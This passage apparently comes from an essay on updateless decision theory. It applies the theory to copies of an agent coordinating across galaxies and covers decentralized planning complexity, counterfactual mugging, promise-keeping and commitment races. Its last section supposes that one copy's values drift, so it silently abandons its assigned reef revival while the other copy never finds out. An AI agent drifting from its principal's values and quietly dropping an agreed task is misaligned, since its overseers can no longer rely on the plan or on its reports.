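The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of years. Suppose that each year a copy observes one of two things and then takes one of two actions. There are 2,046 possible observation histories lasting from one to ten years. A policy must assign an action to each history, so there are $2^{2046}$ possible policies for this one copy, a number with 616 digits.

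Clever methods can avoid checking every policy, but the time they can save is limited. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) compare planning for one agent with planning for several in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. When a single agent can see the whole state of its world, a computer can find the best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For two or more agents that each see only part of the state, they prove that no polynomial-time method exists. The problem is complete for a class called NEXP, and they expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

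In the proof, the agents have to tile a huge square floor. The environment tosses coins to pick two positions and shows one to each agent, who must say which type of tile belongs there. It penalizes them if the two answers couldn't both be part of one correct tiling. After 40 tosses, each agent may see any of about a million positions. To be sure of avoiding a penalty, the agents must work out a correct tiling of the whole floor in advance and both use it. Neither agent affects what the other sees, so causal separation alone doesn't make planning easy.

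*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is easier, only NP-complete, if no agent affects another's surroundings or observations and the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole state. A computer can then quickly check whether a proposed policy is good enough, though nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If the total value is also just the sum of the values of what happens in each galaxy, the problem splits into a separate one for each copy. The sender could therefore leave most decisions to the copies and plan jointly only those where the value of one copy's work depends on another's, such as which copy revives the reef. Even a mediocre plan for these decisions would be good enough if all the copies followed it.

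### Honouring a plan that has become costly

A policy can be the best one in advance and still tell a copy to do something that it would now rather not do. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, gives an extreme case. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's decisions reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

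$$\tfrac12 \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times \$100 = \$4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. But now you know that you won't get the $10,000, and paying only loses you $100.

Causal and evidential agents normally refuse, although both would have promised to pay if asked before the toss. An updateless agent pays. A commenter on Nesov's essay objects that there might just as easily be a "No-mega", who gives $10,000 only to people who would refuse Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only if $4{,}950(1-p) > 10{,}000p$, which means $p$ is below about 33%. So the advice to pay depends on which predictors the agent thought it might meet.

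Copies can face a similar conflict without any predictor. *SUDT*, an essay on a simplified version of UDT, describes a being that creates a million copies of an agent and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, every copy wakes in a green room. If it lands tails, one copy wakes in a green room and all the others wake in red ones. The copies achieve their shared goal if those in green rooms correctly say how the coin landed.

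A copy that wakes in a green room can calculate that the coin landed heads with a probability of 99.9%, because green rooms are much more common after heads. If it assumes that all the others will answer as it does, it seems it should say "heads". But copies that follow this policy succeed only once in 1,000 times, when the coin lands heads, while copies that say "tails" succeed 999 times in 1,000. A commenter replies that a copy can update on what it sees and still answer "tails" if it counts only its share of the credit for a joint decision. Its share is a millionth after heads, when a million copies give the answer, and the whole after tails, when it decides alone. With this weighting, "tails" is about a thousand times better.

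Promises matter when copies want different things. Suppose copy 12 wants forests and copy 700 wants reefs, and neither knows before launch what its galaxy will be like. Each galaxy has an even chance of suiting forests, so that it can support three forests or one reef, or of suiting reefs, so that it can support three reefs or one forest. If each copy makes only what it wants, copy 12 can expect two forests. If both promise to make whatever suits their galaxies best, copy 12 can expect 1.5 forests in its own galaxy and 1.5 in copy 700's, or three in total. But if copy 12 then arrives in a galaxy that suits reefs, keeping its promise means giving up a forest to make reefs for copy 700, which will never know whether it did.

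Copy 700 can act as Omega here by reading copy 12's program before launch and agreeing only if it will keep its promise. A copy that would break its promise gets no agreement and can expect two forests instead of three. An updateless copy therefore keeps its promise even in the galaxy where doing so is a loss. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of this as cooperating with one's past self, which may appeal to people who find updateless advice absurd. If the copies can't read each other's programs, copy 12 has reason to keep its promise only if its choice is tied to copy 700's, as in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. In either case, copy 700's program may have changed since launch, so copy 700 may no longer keep its promise.

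### Discoveries nobody planned for

In theory, a policy under UDT 1.1 covers every possible input, but a real sender can't foresee everything. The sender in the earlier example gave each of the thousand copies an allotment of 18 doubtful planets, expecting about half the copies to find none. If copy 12 then discovers a law of chemistry that makes such planets common everywhere, the fleet is likely to exceed its limit of 10,000, and the plan has no instructions for this discovery.

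Copy 12 could consider what its launch version would have planned if it had thought of this law. It would probably have planned to mine no more than ten planets. But if only half the copies discovered the law and did the same, the fleet would still mine 14,000 planets.

It is often better to leave a decision open until more is known. If $V(a)$ is what an action $a$ will turn out to be worth, then

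$$E\left[\max_a V(a)\right] \ge \max_a E[V(a)].$$

The left side is the expected result of choosing after learning what each action is worth, and the right side is the expected result of choosing now. For example, if one of two actions is worth 100, the other is worth nothing, and nobody yet knows which is which, choosing now is worth 50 on average and choosing later is worth 100. The argument for waiting fails if the later self is likely to judge badly, or if committing now is valuable because others respond to the commitment.

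One proposal for a more practical theory combines the two approaches. An agent uses its present beliefs to judge what its action will cause. To judge what its action implies about versions of itself that have seen something else, it uses the beliefs of its most recent past self that didn't yet know how things would turn out and could still make a commitment. Copy 12 would then manage its own galaxy using what it knows now, and coordinate with copy 700's actions using what both knew when they were last in touch. It would also weigh an old commitment against present needs instead of treating it as absolute. For example, it might break a promise made when one life was at stake if keeping it would destroy a whole world.

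The sender must also assume something about what worlds are possible. For any policy, one can imagine a world that rewards only that policy and punishes every other, so no method of choosing policies does well in every world. UDT 1.1 uses its *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before making any observations, to decide how much weight to give each world. If the prior is badly wrong, every copy will follow the same bad policy.

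### Copies that have thought for different lengths of time

Two copies with the same program and prior can still choose different policies if one has more computing power. Suppose both search through possible plans in the same order and keep the best they have found. Copy 700 stops after a million plans. Copy 12 builds a bigger computer, searches a billion, and finds a slightly better one. Copy 12 then carries out its part of the new plan while copy 700 carries out its part of the old one, and the two parts may not fit together.

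The sender can prevent this by fixing how many steps of computation go into any joint plan, but copy 12 would then have to use a plan it knew to be inferior. Some critics conclude that UDT is the wrong tool for coordination. They would have the copies share only a fixed definition of their values and otherwise coordinate as unrelated agents do, each using whatever methods suit its situation. This would let copies improve their reasoning freely, but nobody has shown that unrelated agents can coordinate so well without communicating.

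Calculation also makes it unclear which beliefs an updateless agent should go back to. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. To an agent that hasn't calculated the digit, a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, as before. An agent that has calculated it and found it odd knows it never had a chance of getting the $10,000. To pay anyway, it must act on beliefs from a time when it knew less mathematics, and those beliefs may have been foolish in other ways. But if agents refuse in such cases, copies that have done different calculations may act on different beliefs. Some people would accept this and have agents update on calculations but not on observations, though others doubt that one can always tell the two apart.

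### Committing too early

Critics also see a conflict between learning facts and bargaining well. Take the two selfish copies that both want the good ship but get nothing if they board the same one. If copy 12 irrevocably commits to the good ship and copy 700 finds out, copy 700 does best to take the poor one. So each copy has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. If both commit to the good ship, both get nothing. An updateless agent might rush into this commitment because it looked good under its prior, when a little more thought would have shown the danger.

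Defenders reply that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant. It can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so information can't hurt it unless someone punishes it merely for knowing. The critics accept this but say the earlier self still faces the problem, because it had to decide, before learning the facts, which of them its later actions would depend on. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and each may expect the other to give way.

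This objection largely doesn't apply to the fleet. Its copies start with the same prior, so before launch they can use their shared random digits to decide which copy gets the good ship. After separation, the copies can't see each other's commitments, so none of them gains anything by committing first. The objection does apply to a copy that meets aliens, because the aliens' prior may not resemble its own.

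### Whether the theory protects values

UDT takes an agent's values as given. In both of McAllister's formulas, the designer has to supply $U$. *SUDT* says, in its author's reply to a comment, that what an agent values is part of the problem and that a decision theory shouldn't restrict it. UDT would therefore help an agent that wanted a disaster to bring one about. The designer also has to state the values completely, and Armstrong's bet showed that the words "my own happiness" don't do this.

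All the copies must also have the same $U$. Dai says his correction to UDT 1.0 is straightforward when every agent has the same program and preferences. Two selfish copies that both want the good ship rank the outcomes differently, so a joint policy has no single ranking to maximize. They would first need a compromise, such as the weighted sum that Oesterheld recommends, and UDT doesn't specify the weights.

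The theory does guard against one kind of change that can affect an agent's choices in the same way as a change of values. An agent that updates in the ordinary way stops giving weight to possibilities its observations have ruled out, which is why it breaks a promise to Omega that it would have made a minute earlier. An updateless agent keeps the weights it started with and, under the assumptions of the tiling theorems, has no reason to rewrite its own responses.

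Neither of these protects a copy against a damaged record or against learning that alters what it wants. Suppose two ships each carry a copy of an updateless agent, whose policy is that copy 1 revives the forest and copy 2 the reef. Copy 2's values then drift until it cares only about forests. It recalculates the best policy by its new values, finds that both copies should revive forests, and does not revive the reef. Copy 1 does its part and never learns that the reef is gone. Storing the finished policy in copy 2's record would not have prevented this, because a copy that no longer wants a reef has no reason to follow a policy of reviving one.
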